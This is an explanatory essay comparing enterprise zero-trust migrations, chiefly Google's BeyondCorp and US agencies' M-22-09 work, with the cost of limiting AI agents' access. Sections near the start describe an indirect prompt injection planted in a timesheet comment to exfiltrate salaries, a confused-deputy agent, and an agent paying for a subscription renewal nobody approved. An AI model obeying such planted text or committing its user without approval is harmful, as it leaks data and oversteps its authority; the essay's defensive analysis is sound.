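# What Enterprise Zero-Trust Migrations Reveal About the Cost of Constraining AI Agents

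## What zero trust is, and what it means not to trust an AI agent

Zero trust is a security model in which a computer system checks every request, wherever on the network it comes from. Each person, device or program gets only the access its work requires, and being connected to the company network does not by itself grant any access. Most organizations built their systems on the assumption that anyone on the internal network belonged there, and many have taken years to switch to zero trust.

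Companies now face the same choice with AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools to read files, query databases or send messages. A company can let an agent use everything that the employee who started it can use, or it can limit the agent and check what it does. Limits take money and time, and organizations that have already imposed them on their own staff and software left records of how much they spent and which parts of the work they never finished.

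### The payroll server

Ambient access is access that comes from being in a particular place, such as on an office network, without a specific grant. Suppose any laptop connected to an office network can reach the payroll server, because the IT department set up the network on the basis that only employees could get into the building. A designer's laptop can then connect to the server, although nobody decided that the designer should have that access. Malicious software that arrived on the laptop by email can connect too. The payroll program may still require a password, but an attacker who can reach the server can try stolen passwords or look for an unpatched flaw.

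*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a network's security check to the one at an airport. Passengers, crew and staff all pass through one checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Because the checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it, zero trust shrinks the area behind each checkpoint. In an office, this could mean moving the check from the edge of the network to directly in front of the payroll server.

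The designer's access breaks a rule much older than the term zero trust. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles, including least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. The main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than to stop attackers. Fewer privileges also leave fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Another of the eight, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Together, these two principles cover most of zero trust.

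The later idea adds distrust of the network. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of concepts for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organization regards as already compromised. John Kindervag coined the term at the research firm Forrester, and Google's BeyondCorp, a move away from a trusted internal network, became a well-known early case. No vendor sells zero trust as a finished product, and when NIST surveyed vendors for its guide, it found none that offered all the necessary components.

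### One request, step by step

Under zero trust, several components handle the clerk's attempt to open the payroll application. In one arrangement that Rose and colleagues describe, a small program on the company laptop picks up the request and passes it on for a decision. To establish who is asking, the clerk signs in with a password and a second factor, and the laptop presents a certificate showing that the company issued the machine. Saltzer and Schroeder called this authenticating, and distinguished it from authorizing, which means granting a principal access to particular information. A principal is anything that can hold access in its own right, such as a person, a device, a program or an AI agent.

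A component called the policy engine then decides whether to allow the request. Its inputs include the company's rules about this clerk, the state of the laptop (such as whether it has its security updates), the payroll server's conditions for anyone who connects, and any current warnings about attacks. The engine logs its decision. If it approves the request, a companion component, the policy administrator, issues a credential for this one session and configures the enforcement point, which lets requests through or blocks them. Here the enforcement point is chiefly a gateway in front of the payroll server, which is the only thing the server communicates with. The connection covers only payroll and closes when the clerk finishes or the session times out. If the clerk wants the contracts database an hour later, the policy engine has to make a separate decision.

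The designer's laptop, on the same network, gets a no.

A policy engine can evaluate each request alone or compare it with what the principal usually does. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. An engine that keeps a history can raise an alert when the count passes 100. An engine that evaluates each request alone may miss this, because the employee has permission to open each record.

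### The same task, given to an agent

Suppose the company hands the month-end payroll check to an AI agent. The agent has to compare timesheets with payroll records, correct the mismatches and write to the affected employees.

An AI agent works faster than the clerk. It may routinely need to read every record in the company within a few minutes, so an alert at 100 records a day is useless, and a wrong correction can reach every payslip before anyone looks. A company can also start two hundred agents in the morning and shut them all down by noon. If they share one account, nobody can tell from the log which agent changed what. Agents also have no fixed job. Access rules for people depend heavily on job descriptions, but the same agent may check payroll in the morning and book travel in the afternoon.

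An agent also differs from ordinary software. A script that exports payroll data each night runs the same queries in the same order, so an engineer can read the code, list what it touches and grant exactly that access. An agent chooses its steps as it works. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, compares an employee, conventional software and an agent in a hypothetical invoice task. All three can process an approved invoice, but they respond differently when a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The employee recognizes that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks someone. The conventional software stops because a renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription supports its task and try to pay, even without an attacker or a malfunction.

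Attackers can also redirect an agent through the text it reads. Suppose someone writes in the comment field of a timesheet that whoever processes it should also email the full salary table to a certain address. The nightly script would copy that sentence as data, but an agent might carry it out. This attack, called prompt injection, plants text in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023 on applications built around language models, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026). *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* calls this form "indirect" because the attacker only leaves text for the agent to find and never talks to it.

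*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces the weakness to how a model takes in text, though it overstates a little in saying that everything in the context carries equal authority, whatever its origin. Developers do train models to rank a user's instructions above the contents of a document, which makes a model less likely to follow instructions planted there but doesn't rule it out. So the paper is still right that a filter for malicious text doesn't fix the underlying problem if the agent behind it can still take any action.

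### Why a valid credential settles so little

The redirected payroll agent passes the same checks as the clerk. Its identity is genuine, and the machine it runs on is up to date. It is allowed to use the payroll system, and also email, because it has to write to employees. The checks therefore don't stop it from sending the salary table outside the company.

Rose and colleagues concede a version of this for people: an attacker who holds a human resources employee's credentials and laptop may still get into the employee database. They also warned, in 2020, that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something that the attacker has no privilege to do. (They had in mind programs that administer security, which at the time were the likely candidates.)

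Computer scientists call the underlying problem the confused deputy, after an incident in about 1977. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the staff had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

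Nobody forged anything, and Hardy points out that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the staff widened the compiler's access. From then on, the compiler ran with both the customer's authority and its own and had no way to keep them apart, which made it a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer who wanted debugging output in a file would have to hand over a token for that file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

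For an AI agent, the confusion can come from the user or from the material the agent reads. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example of the first: an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The failure occurs when the employee isn't permitted to access the salary database but the agent is, and the agent answers using its own permission. The timesheet comment is an example of the second. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes that case this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

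These need different checks. *SudoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, separates them by presenting scenarios in pairs. In some pairs only the user's permissions change, and in others only the verified status of a document changes. An agent has to get both halves right, so one that refuses everything can't score well. Other pairs use a document from a verified colleague both times, and the right response depends on what the session permits. A company that can reliably stop fake senders therefore still has to decide what a real colleague's memo may cause an agent to do.

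The lapsed subscription fits neither pattern, since nobody misled the agent and its user had every right to give it the task. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount under the limit. OpenAI argues that permission for each component of the payment does not amount to permission for the contract, so permission has to be tied to the task, and a new commitment needs approval from outside the agent. This goes further than the checks on the clerk, because the enforcement point has to take into account what the agent is supposed to be doing.

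### How much to distrust an agent

An untrusted principal is one whose requests a company limits and checks because it may err, misbehave or be manipulated. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), supported putting agents in that class in October 2026, when he argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models like insider risks, the dangers posed by people who already have legitimate access.

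The case for not trusting a model holds even if the model isn't malicious. Nadella writes that engineers can trace the behavior of older software to a particular piece of code but cannot do so for a model. Companies are nonetheless giving models their most sensitive data and letting them take critical actions. The company that deploys a model remains responsible for it, whatever assurances the provider gives. Having one model watch another is not enough, because the second model is also a black box. Nadella wants a model's reasoning to be readable but does not consider the written reasoning dependable. Companies therefore need to put the controls outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them, assume from the start that the model is compromised, and make sure that an authorized person can always stop it mid-task.

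Nadella repeated the point to a banking audience in Sydney in November. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports the speech and adds that a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights over the treasury account, because ability is separate from delegated authority. Microsoft sells products for managing identity and access, so it stands to gain if companies take the advice. The reasoning still seems sound, and the confused deputy problem supports it independently. Neely's essay lists seven principles, including tamper-proof records of every meaningful action and continuous testing of the whole system, but gives no idea of what any of them costs.

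The argument for broad access is that least privilege requires somebody to know what a job needs, while much of the appeal of agents is that they can do jobs whose steps nobody has worked out. Suppose the payroll check finds that an employee's hours dropped by a fifth in March, and an email from the employee's manager explains the move to a four-day week. An agent with all of the clerk's access finds the email and corrects the record. An agent limited to timesheets and payroll can only report the mismatch, and the clerk has to search for the explanation. Nobody drawing up an access list in advance would have included the mailbox that held the email.

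Tight limits can also be counterproductive. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may push users toward tools with less oversight, leaving the company with the risk but no log of it. OpenAI sells agents and so has a commercial reason to dislike friction, but Rose and colleagues make a related point for NIST, which does not sell them. They note that an organization could cut a resource off from the network and allow access only through a directly connected terminal, but that in most cases this would be disproportionate and could keep people from doing their work. Hardy saw the problem on a small scale at Tymshare, where every added restriction on opening files broke some legitimate program. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025), published a year before Nadella's essay, advised companies to treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat", even as it warned that agents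 could become double agents.

How much access limits hamper an agent depends largely on how much of its useful work needs access that nobody would have listed beforehand. For a payroll check that repeats every month, the share is probably small, and an administrator can watch the agent for a few months and grant access to what it uses. For an agent told to find out why overtime has gone up, it could be most of the work. Access that makes the agent more useful also adds danger, because any outsider can send text to the agent through the same mailbox that held the explanation for the four-day week.

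### Six kinds of cost

The company has to pay for six kinds of work to move the payroll agent from the clerk's full access to narrow access of its own. Restricting people or ordinary programs takes the same six kinds of work.

*Inventory* means finding out which agents are running, who is responsible for them, what data and systems each one touches, and which business processes would stop without them. Rose and colleagues expect that gaps in this knowledge will most often cause a business process to fail, because the policy engine denies requests when it has too little information about them. Systems that a department set up without telling the IT staff are a particular risk.

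*Identity* is the work of giving each principal its own account or credential and retiring the shared ones. A program gets a machine identity, which is the account it uses when no person is operating it. If an agent uses the clerk's login, nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. OpenAI recommends giving the agent its own identity, recording which person it acts for, and issuing credentials that expire quickly and fit one task.

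*Writing policy* means deciding, rule by rule, who may do what to which resource. Security staff cannot do it alone because they do not know, for example, why payroll needs the contracts database in April. Rose and colleagues want data owners and business process owners to work out the requirements together. With an agent, someone also has to decide which actions need a human's approval first.

*Enforcement* includes buying or building the gateways that apply the rules, placing them in front of each resource, and reworking old applications that cannot operate behind one. For agents it also includes sandboxes, isolated environments that limit which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. Few sets of rules are right the first time, so a careful organization begins in audit mode, in which the system logs what a new rule would have blocked but does not block it. Audit mode takes time,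 and someone has to read the logs.

*Exceptions* are recorded permissions to keep working under the old, broader access. They take up staff time, because someone has to review, track and eventually close each one, and the old risk remains while an exception is open. Exceptions can stay open for a long time. Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to run old and new arrangements side by side indefinitely, and they suggest that attackers may concentrate on whatever has not yet moved.

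*Operation* covers everything after the rules take effect. Staff have to update the rules when systems or jobs change, help people who are locked out, and keep the policy engine running, since an outage there can stop the whole organization. Operation also includes the productivity lost when a person or an agent waits for permission, or gives up on a task that the old access would have allowed. In 2020 Rose and colleagues could find no rigorous study of how employees behave under zero trust, only work on related subjects such as security fatigue, the point at which people face so many rules and prompts that their output suffers. Lost productivity is easy to leave out of a budget because it falls on other departments. If the clerk spends twenty minutes a day approving the agent's requests, payroll loses that time, and it won't appear in the security team's accounts.

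## Google's move away from a trusted internal network

Google spent more than a decade removing ambient access from its own offices, and in 2023 it still hadn't quite finished. Its engineers described the project, called BeyondCorp, while they worked on it, mostly in the magazine of USENIX, a computing association. They were writing about their own project, and Google sells a product based on it. Their articles are therefore better evidence of the difficulties, which they had no reason to exaggerate, than of the benefits.

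*How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) reports that Google had concluded by 2011 that its old network was a problem. Employees in the office could reach internal applications directly, but anyone working elsewhere needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that makes a distant computer behave as if it were plugged in at the office. The VPN was a nuisance for the growing number of people working from home, from hotels and on phones. Some contractors needed only a few tools but worked in the building, on the same network as everyone else. Employees also regularly brought in laptops that attackers had already compromised.

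Google first moved most of its computers to a network that gave them no special access. Max Saltonstall, a technical director at the company, called that migration "mostly complete" in *Google BeyondCorp*, a February 2018 interview with Software Engineering Daily. Google then had to deal with everything that hadn't fitted, and was still doing so in June 2023.

### A second network beside the old one

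Google built a second network with the final restrictions already in place and moved computers to it as they became ready. A laptop on this network could reach the internet and a few basic services, but it could reach internal applications only through gateways that checked who was asking. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google considered closing off one server after another but decided against it because the closures would have been hard to coordinate and each one could have stopped somebody's work.

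Any program that relied on a direct connection to a server would fail there. Peck and colleagues intended this, because Google couldn't assume that such connections were encrypted or that anything had checked who was making them. Much of the project then consisted of finding those programs before users ran into the failures.

Google had to identify each computer before it could move some to the restricted network and leave others on the old one. It installed an identifying certificate on every company computer and reconfigured the office network to require one for access. This required a new system for issuing certificates, installation tools for each operating system, changes to the network switches, and a policy server that assigned each machine to a network through those switches. Separate teams worked on these in parallel.

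Google introduced the policy server cautiously, with initial rules that only reproduced the existing assignments. The server ran in audit mode, comparing its decisions with those already in force, until the two rarely differed. Peck and colleagues write that this layer took years to deploy fully. Several more years passed before the server could consider each machine's condition. All of this was groundwork, because identifying a machine by its certificate doesn't limit what it can reach.

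### Fifteen records of one laptop

Google wanted a computer's access to depend on its condition, such as whether it had the latest security patches and an encrypted disk. That required an accurate inventory of computers, which became a large project in its own right. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day.

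The sources identified machines in different ways. One system might store an asset number, another the hard drive's serial number, and a third the network card's address. Software had to match all three to the same laptop. A repair could break the match, because technicians replace hard drives and motherboards and sometimes swap them between machines. People also mistyped numbers when new equipment arrived. Some records mixed data from two laptops, and someone might have to find the machines and read their labels to separate them.

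Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatches in a tiny fraction of records could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they needed. As a side benefit, the share of machines with up-to-date patches rose as the data improved.

A company that wants to give each AI agent an identity will have to decide when a changed agent counts as a different one. An agent consists of a model, its instructions, its tools and its credentials, and staff can change any of these while the agent keeps its name. Google settled a similar question for laptops with a simple rule. If the certificate changes, the inventory treats the laptop as a different device, even when everything else about it is the same.

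### The gateway in front of the applications

Google's main enforcement point was the access proxy, a gateway in front of its internal web applications. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that Google extended servers it already ran in front of its websites to spread the load and handle encryption. Engineers added checks on the user and the machine, rules about who could open which application, and central logging. According to *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), the proxy ran its checks on every request, and they were the same whether an engineer opened the code review tool in a coffee shop or in the office.

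Google moved each application in steps. At first, employees reached it directly from the old network or through the VPN. Google then added the proxy as another route, for people outside the office or on the restricted network, and kept the direct route open. Later, it closed the direct route and sent everybody through the proxy. While both routes were open, the application's owners could find faults and their colleagues still had a working route.

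One team could not configure every application, so Google let application owners write and maintain their own part of the proxy's configuration. Cittadini and colleagues report that the time needed to put a service behind the proxy fell to minutes. That figure covers only the setup. Some applications needed reworking before they could run behind the proxy, and the teams that owned them spent their own time on that work.

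Central rules were useful in an emergency. When a serious flaw turned up in plugins that shipped with the Chrome browser, Google wrote one rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

However, the proxy's rules were broad. They could let a group of vendors open a particular web application, but the proxy might not be able to determine whether a particular user could change a particular record. Google left those decisions to the applications, and Cittadini and colleagues were happy with that arrangement. The same arrangement would do less to contain an AI agent, because a payroll agent redirected by a comment in a timesheet would pass the same checks as the payroll clerk.

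### Rehearsing the restrictions

Google didn't know in advance which connections each employee's work depended on, so its engineers measured them. They sampled traffic from every switch in the company and compared it with the rules of the restricted network. According to Ward and Beyer, this produced an ordered list of traffic that would have failed, which engineers could trace to particular users, machines and tasks. Because sampling misses some traffic, Google also installed a simulator on employees' computers. It checked all incoming and outgoing traffic against the same rules while the computers stayed on the old network.

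The simulator had a logging mode, the same as audit mode, and an enforcement mode, which blocked connections that broke the new rules. Users who got stuck could switch back to logging.

In 2014, Ward and Beyer described how Google decided when a computer could move to the restricted network. Engineers looked for machines on which more than 99.9% of traffic had complied with the new rules for 30 days in a row, and turned on enforcement mode where the figure was above 99.99%. If a machine then ran for another 30 days without trouble, the inventory recorded this, and the policy server could assign the machine to the restricted network the next time it connected. The trial took about two months per machine, but software ran it on many machines at once.

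In Saltonstall's simpler 2018 account, software replayed an employee's last 30 days of traffic against the new rules. If everything would have worked, the software automatically emailed the employee and scheduled the machine to move seven days later. Operations staff handled unusual cases.

The logs helped Google set priorities. If a thousand people needed a financial tool and only a dozen needed a travel planner, the financial tool went first. Engineers also found services that Google had supposedly shut down but that were still running, with no clear purpose. Other problems were obvious without much analysis. For example, many employees kept their files on shared servers whose protocols lacked the encryption and identity checks that Google wanted. The company started a major project to move those files to local disks with secure backup, or to services such as Google Drive. A few programs,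 including some for computer-aided design, relied so heavily on the file servers that they needed special treatment.

A month of logs can still omit something important. Saltonstall gives the example of an employee whose computer moves in June. In December the employee opens a year-end accounting tool and gets an error, because the proxy can't handle that tool yet and it didn't appear in the logs from the 30 days before the move. The percentage thresholds have a related weakness. They are based on traffic, so a small tool that somebody uses once a month for something essential can fall within the last hundredth of a percent. Google also needed a way for support staff to find out why the proxy had refused a request, which Saltonstall says the team hadn't foreseen.

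The method also relies on work being repetitive. If an agent's tasks rarely repeat, rules that fit last month's log could block much of next month's work.

### Half the computers in a year

Once its browser applications were behind the proxy, Google switched on the automatic process, and within a year it had moved more than half of the company's computers to the restricted network. The move was fast, and Peck and colleagues present it as dramatic progress, but it followed long groundwork on certificates and the proxy and covered the computers that were easier to move.

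At first, Google moved a computer to the restricted network only if its history showed that its user's applications would work there. New computers had no history to analyze, so they started on the old network. Their users, like anyone else who hadn't moved yet, could then start using applications that wouldn't work on the restricted one. After fixing the most common problem applications, Google stopped requiring this evidence. It put all computers on the restricted network, site by site, and made exceptions for people whose jobs required an application that still failed there.

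BeyondCorp added little to the workload of Google's help desk. It initially accounted for 0.8% of the issues that support staff handled, and by 2017 for 0.3%. Peck and colleagues add that it caused 30% fewer support issues than similar internal changes. Google had trained local technicians, emailed people before their computers moved and let those with urgent work postpone the move themselves. The percentages don't measure how much time employees lost, though. Google put a lot of effort into helping people solve access problems on their own, and the help desk's figures leave out the time they spent doing so.

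*BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's proxy served about 12 million refusal pages a day. Google was managing about a quarter of a million computers at the time, going by the title of a white paper cited in *BeyondCorp* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018), so that would be nearly 50 refusals per machine per day. Hardly anyone would put up with that many, so most of them presumably went to programs that kept retrying, or to outsiders probing the proxy, which anyone on the internet can reach.

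There were too many access refusals to investigate by hand, since even an experienced engineer might need several minutes to explain one. Google built a portal that explained them automatically. If a user had to belong to a certain group to open an application, the portal named the group and linked to the page for requesting membership. It showed less detail to users and machines with a low trust level, because a good explanation of a refusal is also useful to an attacker.

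Google also withdrew access that people had stopped needing. If an employee had used the VPN for 45 days only to reach things that worked without it, software sent a warning, and the VPN access expired 30 days later unless the employee used something that did require it. (Netflix did something similar with the permissions of its software.)

Peck and colleagues say that, by their "rough estimates", the productivity gains "easily outweigh the implementation costs of BeyondCorp", but they don't show the calculation. They attribute these gains to remote work, since employees outside the office could open web applications without starting a VPN first, and Google had less VPN use to support. The claim could be right. If 50,000 people each saved one minute per working day, the total would be about 100 working years every year. But AI agents never had to start a VPN, so a company that restricts its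 agents shouldn't count on similar savings.

Google was also an easy case because it had long preferred applications that run in a browser, and the proxy handled browser traffic best. Peck and colleagues call the company "somewhat unique in the industry" for this preference. A firm that still runs old desktop programs will start with a larger share of applications that are hard to migrate.

### What had come to depend on the old network

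*BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened to the hard cases in Google's migration. According to the abstract, these cases were the last 20% of the migration and took disproportionate effort.

Some of these applications used web protocols but couldn't easily present the machine's certificate to the proxy. Others had to talk to various servers in protocols the proxy didn't carry. Some applications accepted connections only from a fixed list of network addresses, which is the kind of trust Google was trying to abolish. And some teams could use the proxy but found it too slow, especially if the nearest proxy was far away. The affected work included financial operations and physical security, so Google couldn't simply stop it.

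Google had already found partial solutions. Peck and colleagues describe a helper program on the laptop that supplied the certificate for simple tools, and an encrypted tunnel that carried other traffic, but only to the servers an application needed. In some cases the proxy accepted traffic without a certificate if it came from the restricted network. The engineers were comfortable with this as a temporary measure because a computer needed a certificate to join that network, but it still meant trusting a request based on where it came from.

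Several of the troublesome applications had plenty of users but no official support inside Google. Gonçalves and colleagues write that these applications had "accidentally worked" because the old network allowed so much. Presumably somebody had installed a program, it had connected, and a department had built its routine around it without anyone deciding that it should have that access. Gonçalves and colleagues draw a general lesson: "When ambient privilege exists, expect systems and users to become dependent on it."

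Unrecorded dependence on ambient access probably matters more to a company with AI agents than any of Google's percentages. When somebody grants access explicitly, the grant is recorded, and an administrator can look it up and revoke it. Ambient access leaves no such record. Unless someone is watching the traffic, the company learns what depends on that access only when it goes away, and that may include part of the business.

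Suppose a company gives its payroll agent access to everything a payroll clerk can reach. After a year, other departments may rely on corrections the agent can make only because it reads the clerk's email, so revoking that access would break their work too. If the company restricts the agent on its first day, it still has to argue about email access, but no one's work depends on that access yet.

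### Exceptions that outlived their purpose

People who needed one of the incompatible applications could get an exception and stay on the old network. Google had too many employees to approve each exception by hand, so it let full-time staff grant themselves one by choosing from a list of work known to be incompatible. Temporary workers and vendors had to ask through their manager. Support teams could request new categories for new kinds of work, and the list grew more complicated.

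The restricted network itself had openings, which Google called "holes", that let certain traffic through no matter who sent it. One allowed computers to reach printers directly. Another was for SSH, a tool for controlling a remote computer, because some engineers needed more bandwidth than they could get otherwise. A third kept a direct route open to IRC, an old chat system that the engineers who run Google's services use in emergencies. People repairing a broken proxy can't depend on it to talk to each other. The openings lasted much longer than Google had expected, and so many people used them that it was often hard to name one executive who was responsible.

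Earlier articles describe a stricter regime. Osborn and colleagues wrote in 2016 that every exception had an owner and an expiry date, which software enforced. A year later, Peck and colleagues wrote that Google made an opening in the restricted network for a service only when there was a concrete plan to make it compliant. Yet Gonçalves and colleagues list expiry and renewal among the lessons learned, as the minimum that an exception should have, which suggests that many of Google's had neither. The accounts may concern different lists, since Osborn and colleagues were writing about exceptions that service owners had to answer for, while the later trouble was largely with exceptions held by users. Alternatively, discipline may have slipped. King and colleagues, writing in 2018 about laptop security rules, offer a good test: if somebody keeps renewing an exception, the rule isn't working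 and needs a redesign.

Early success made the problem worse, because once the main rollout had gone well, management's support for moving the remaining work declined and the development of solutions for it was underfunded. Google also switched off the traffic analysis that had shown which incompatible applications people were using. Gonçalves and colleagues give neither a date nor a reason, but it may have been because the analysis was meant to help move the majority of users, who had already moved. Without it, the BeyondCorp team lost track of the remaining users. They were in broad groups of dozens to thousands, their number was growing, and the team understood their needs less and less.

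The large number of computers moved by that point understated the remaining risk, because some work, including financial operations, still depended on the old network.

Google's own advice had stressed executive support. In 2017 Peck and colleagues called top management's backing a prerequisite, and in 2019 Tishbi and colleagues told other companies to get executive support early "and keep it", adding that Google made a point of renewing its own. According to the later account, Google had not renewed enough of that support.

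### The cleanup

Google built a restricted VPN for programs that the proxy couldn't serve. An ordinary VPN gives a remote computer broad access to the office network, but this one connected each user only to a preset list of servers. It used the same access decisions as the rest of BeyondCorp, and it also worked for equipment on which extra software couldn't be installed.

When the pandemic closed the offices, the people who still relied on the old network lost access to it, because it existed only inside them. Some could work by remotely controlling a computer at the office, but others had no suitable equipment. Many teams turned to the ordinary VPN, which was familiar and available worldwide. During 2020 and 2021, support teams and security staff adjusted the VPN's rules to fit this work. Google could then revoke those users' access to the old network, provided they kept using the VPN when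 they returned to the office.

In 2017 Escobedo and colleagues had looked forward to shutting the VPN down entirely, but Google later used it for its hardest cases. Gonçalves and colleagues admit that the VPN was a compromise, because it still based trust on the network. They defend it on the practical grounds that Google knew who owned each kind of traffic it allowed, and could later move that traffic to the restricted VPN. Google also removed the ambient access, so nothing new could come to depend on it unnoticed. This last argument seems the strongest, because an imperfect limit that applies now keeps the problem from growing while engineers work on a better one.

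Google closed the openings in the restricted network one at a time. It moved printing to an outside cloud service that works over ordinary web connections, and it gave SSH users their own proxy. It moved the emergency chat servers to the infrastructure that runs Google's public services, where trusted machines could reach them through the access proxy. Engineers made sure this would still work in the disasters they had planned for.

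Finding the right people was harder. For each group with exceptions, the team looked for someone who supported the application, worked out a replacement with them, tested it, and announced a date months ahead. The move itself took several days. Users could opt out without asking anyone, but only for a limited time, and they had to describe what they were doing and, if possible, name someone who supported it. Their answers gave Google some of the information it had lost along with the traffic analysis.

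Teams that couldn't meet a deadline could escalate to the project's sponsor through their management chain, and some got more time that way. Large groups whose application had no official support used the same route to find a team to take it on. If no team would, Gonçalves and colleagues advise getting executives either to fund support or to end that way of working. The BeyondCorp team was too small to work with every group, so it gave small groups a deadline, office hours they could book, and a best-effort search for someone who knew their tools. The alternative was to hope that teams would update their systems in their own time. The engineers call this the "wait it out" strategy and say it won't bring about large-scale change.

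### What remained, and what it cost

In June 2023, twelve years after Google recognized the problem, some specialized work still ran over the ordinary VPN. Gonçalves and colleagues wrote that Google was moving that work to more suitable replacements.

Google has since turned its attention to AI agents. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a Google paper published in May, identifies three assumptions behind BeyondCorp that no longer suffice: that whoever asks for access is human, that they act at human speed, and that the application is the right place to draw the boundary. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a new model in which Google controls access to individual resources and actions instead of whole applications, using fixed rules for some decisions and an AI system for others. This addresses the gap that the access proxy left for applications to fill. In *What is Beyond Zero?*, Afifi-Sabet (2026)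 quotes two Google security executives, Heather Adkins and Archana Ramamoorthy, who warn that attackers can match the speed of AI agents in taking over privileged accounts. In its announcement, *Going Beyond Zero*, Google promises further papers with data on how the implementation is going.

Google published no total cost for BeyondCorp, and its articles give no budget or headcount. The total would have been hard to calculate even inside the company, because the core team kept changing in size, borrowed specialists and left much of the work to application owners.

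Saltonstall came closest to giving a figure in the 2018 interview, when he said that BeyondCorp had taken "many years with many, many teams and hundreds of person hours". He must have misspoken about the hours, since even 900 would be only about half a year's work for one engineer. He also said that the migration was about as much work as the design, so a company that pays for designing and building its new controls, but not for moving people and programs onto them, has covered roughly half the job. His comparison also leaves out most of the cleanup, which Google had yet to do when he gave the interview.

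## US civilian agencies and the Justice Department's bill

Google chose to restrict access and set its own pace, but US civilian agencies had a deadline. In January 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, told them to meet a list of zero-trust goals by September 30, 2024, the end of the fiscal year. Outside auditors have since examined the agencies' plans, and the Justice Department has published a price for part of its own work, whereas Google's articles include no outside check or price.

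The push began with the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which attackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network management software. The breach reached several federal agencies, including the Justice Department. In May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to plan a move to zero trust, and OMB's memorandum, known as M-22-09, set out what they had to do. (The military has its own program, with a 2027 deadline.)

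### What the memorandum required

OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) gave agencies 30 days to name someone to lead the work and 60 days to submit a plan. It grouped its goals under identity, devices, networks, applications and data.

The identity rules were the most detailed. Staff had to sign in through centrally managed accounts, using a second factor that a fake website can't capture, such as federal employees' smart cards. Codes sent by text message no longer qualified, because people can be fooled into typing them into a fake site. Staff had to sign in to each application instead of to the network, and agencies had to consider at least one fact about the device, such as whether its patches were up to date, before letting them in. OMB also noted that many agencies granted permissions by fixed job role, and it wanted finer rules that could change with the circumstances.

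Agencies also had to keep a complete inventory of their devices, run intrusion-detection software on them, and encrypt web traffic inside their own networks as well as outside. OMB knew the encryption requirement would be awkward. Agencies could have told browsers to refuse all unencrypted connections to their websites, but the biggest obstacle to doing so was internal sites that had never supported encryption. Like the programs Google found on its old network, these sites worked only because nobody had yet enforced the rule.

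The requirement most like Google's method applied to a single application. Each agency had to choose an internal system that required a login and held moderately sensitive information, and make it fully usable over the public internet without a VPN within a year. Doing this safely required monitoring, protection against attacks that flood a server with traffic, and an enforced access policy, so each agency had to build a small version of the whole zero-trust arrangement.

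Some of the goals were modest. Agencies had to start on a plan to divide their networks into isolated parts but didn't have to finish by 2024. They also had to be on "a clear, shared path" toward protecting each kind of data according to its sensitivity. OMB described the target as early maturity and the strategy as a starting point. An agency could therefore meet every goal on time and still have a network where an intruder could move from one system to many others.

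OMB asked agencies for fiscal 2024 budget estimates but told them to pay for the first two years from their own funds or seek other sources, such as the government's Technology Modernization Fund. Much of the early spending probably came from general IT budgets, which makes it hard to trace now.

### 87% of the goals, or 5 agencies out of 22

In 2024 officials reported that agencies' progress had risen from 81% to 87%, with some agencies above 90%. But planning was still under way. Biometric Update's *US federal agencies shift focus from perimeter to data* reports a November 7 deadline for agencies to submit their zero-trust implementation plans, more than five weeks after they were supposed to have reached the goals.

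Two years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and performance for Congress, reported much less favorable results. Its audit, *Cybersecurity* (2026), published on November 18, covers 22 large civilian agencies. Almost all had plans for zero trust, but as of August only five had addressed all the guidance that GAO selected from OMB and from NIST, the standards institute. GAO made 40 recommendations to the other 17.

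*Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) lists the five as the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration. The headline overstates the finding, because GAO assessed the agencies' plans against the guidance and interviewed officials but didn't test whether a stolen password would still get an intruder into a payroll system. An agency could therefore pass this audit with an excellent plan and half-built gateways, and one with strong controls would do badly if its paperwork was poor.

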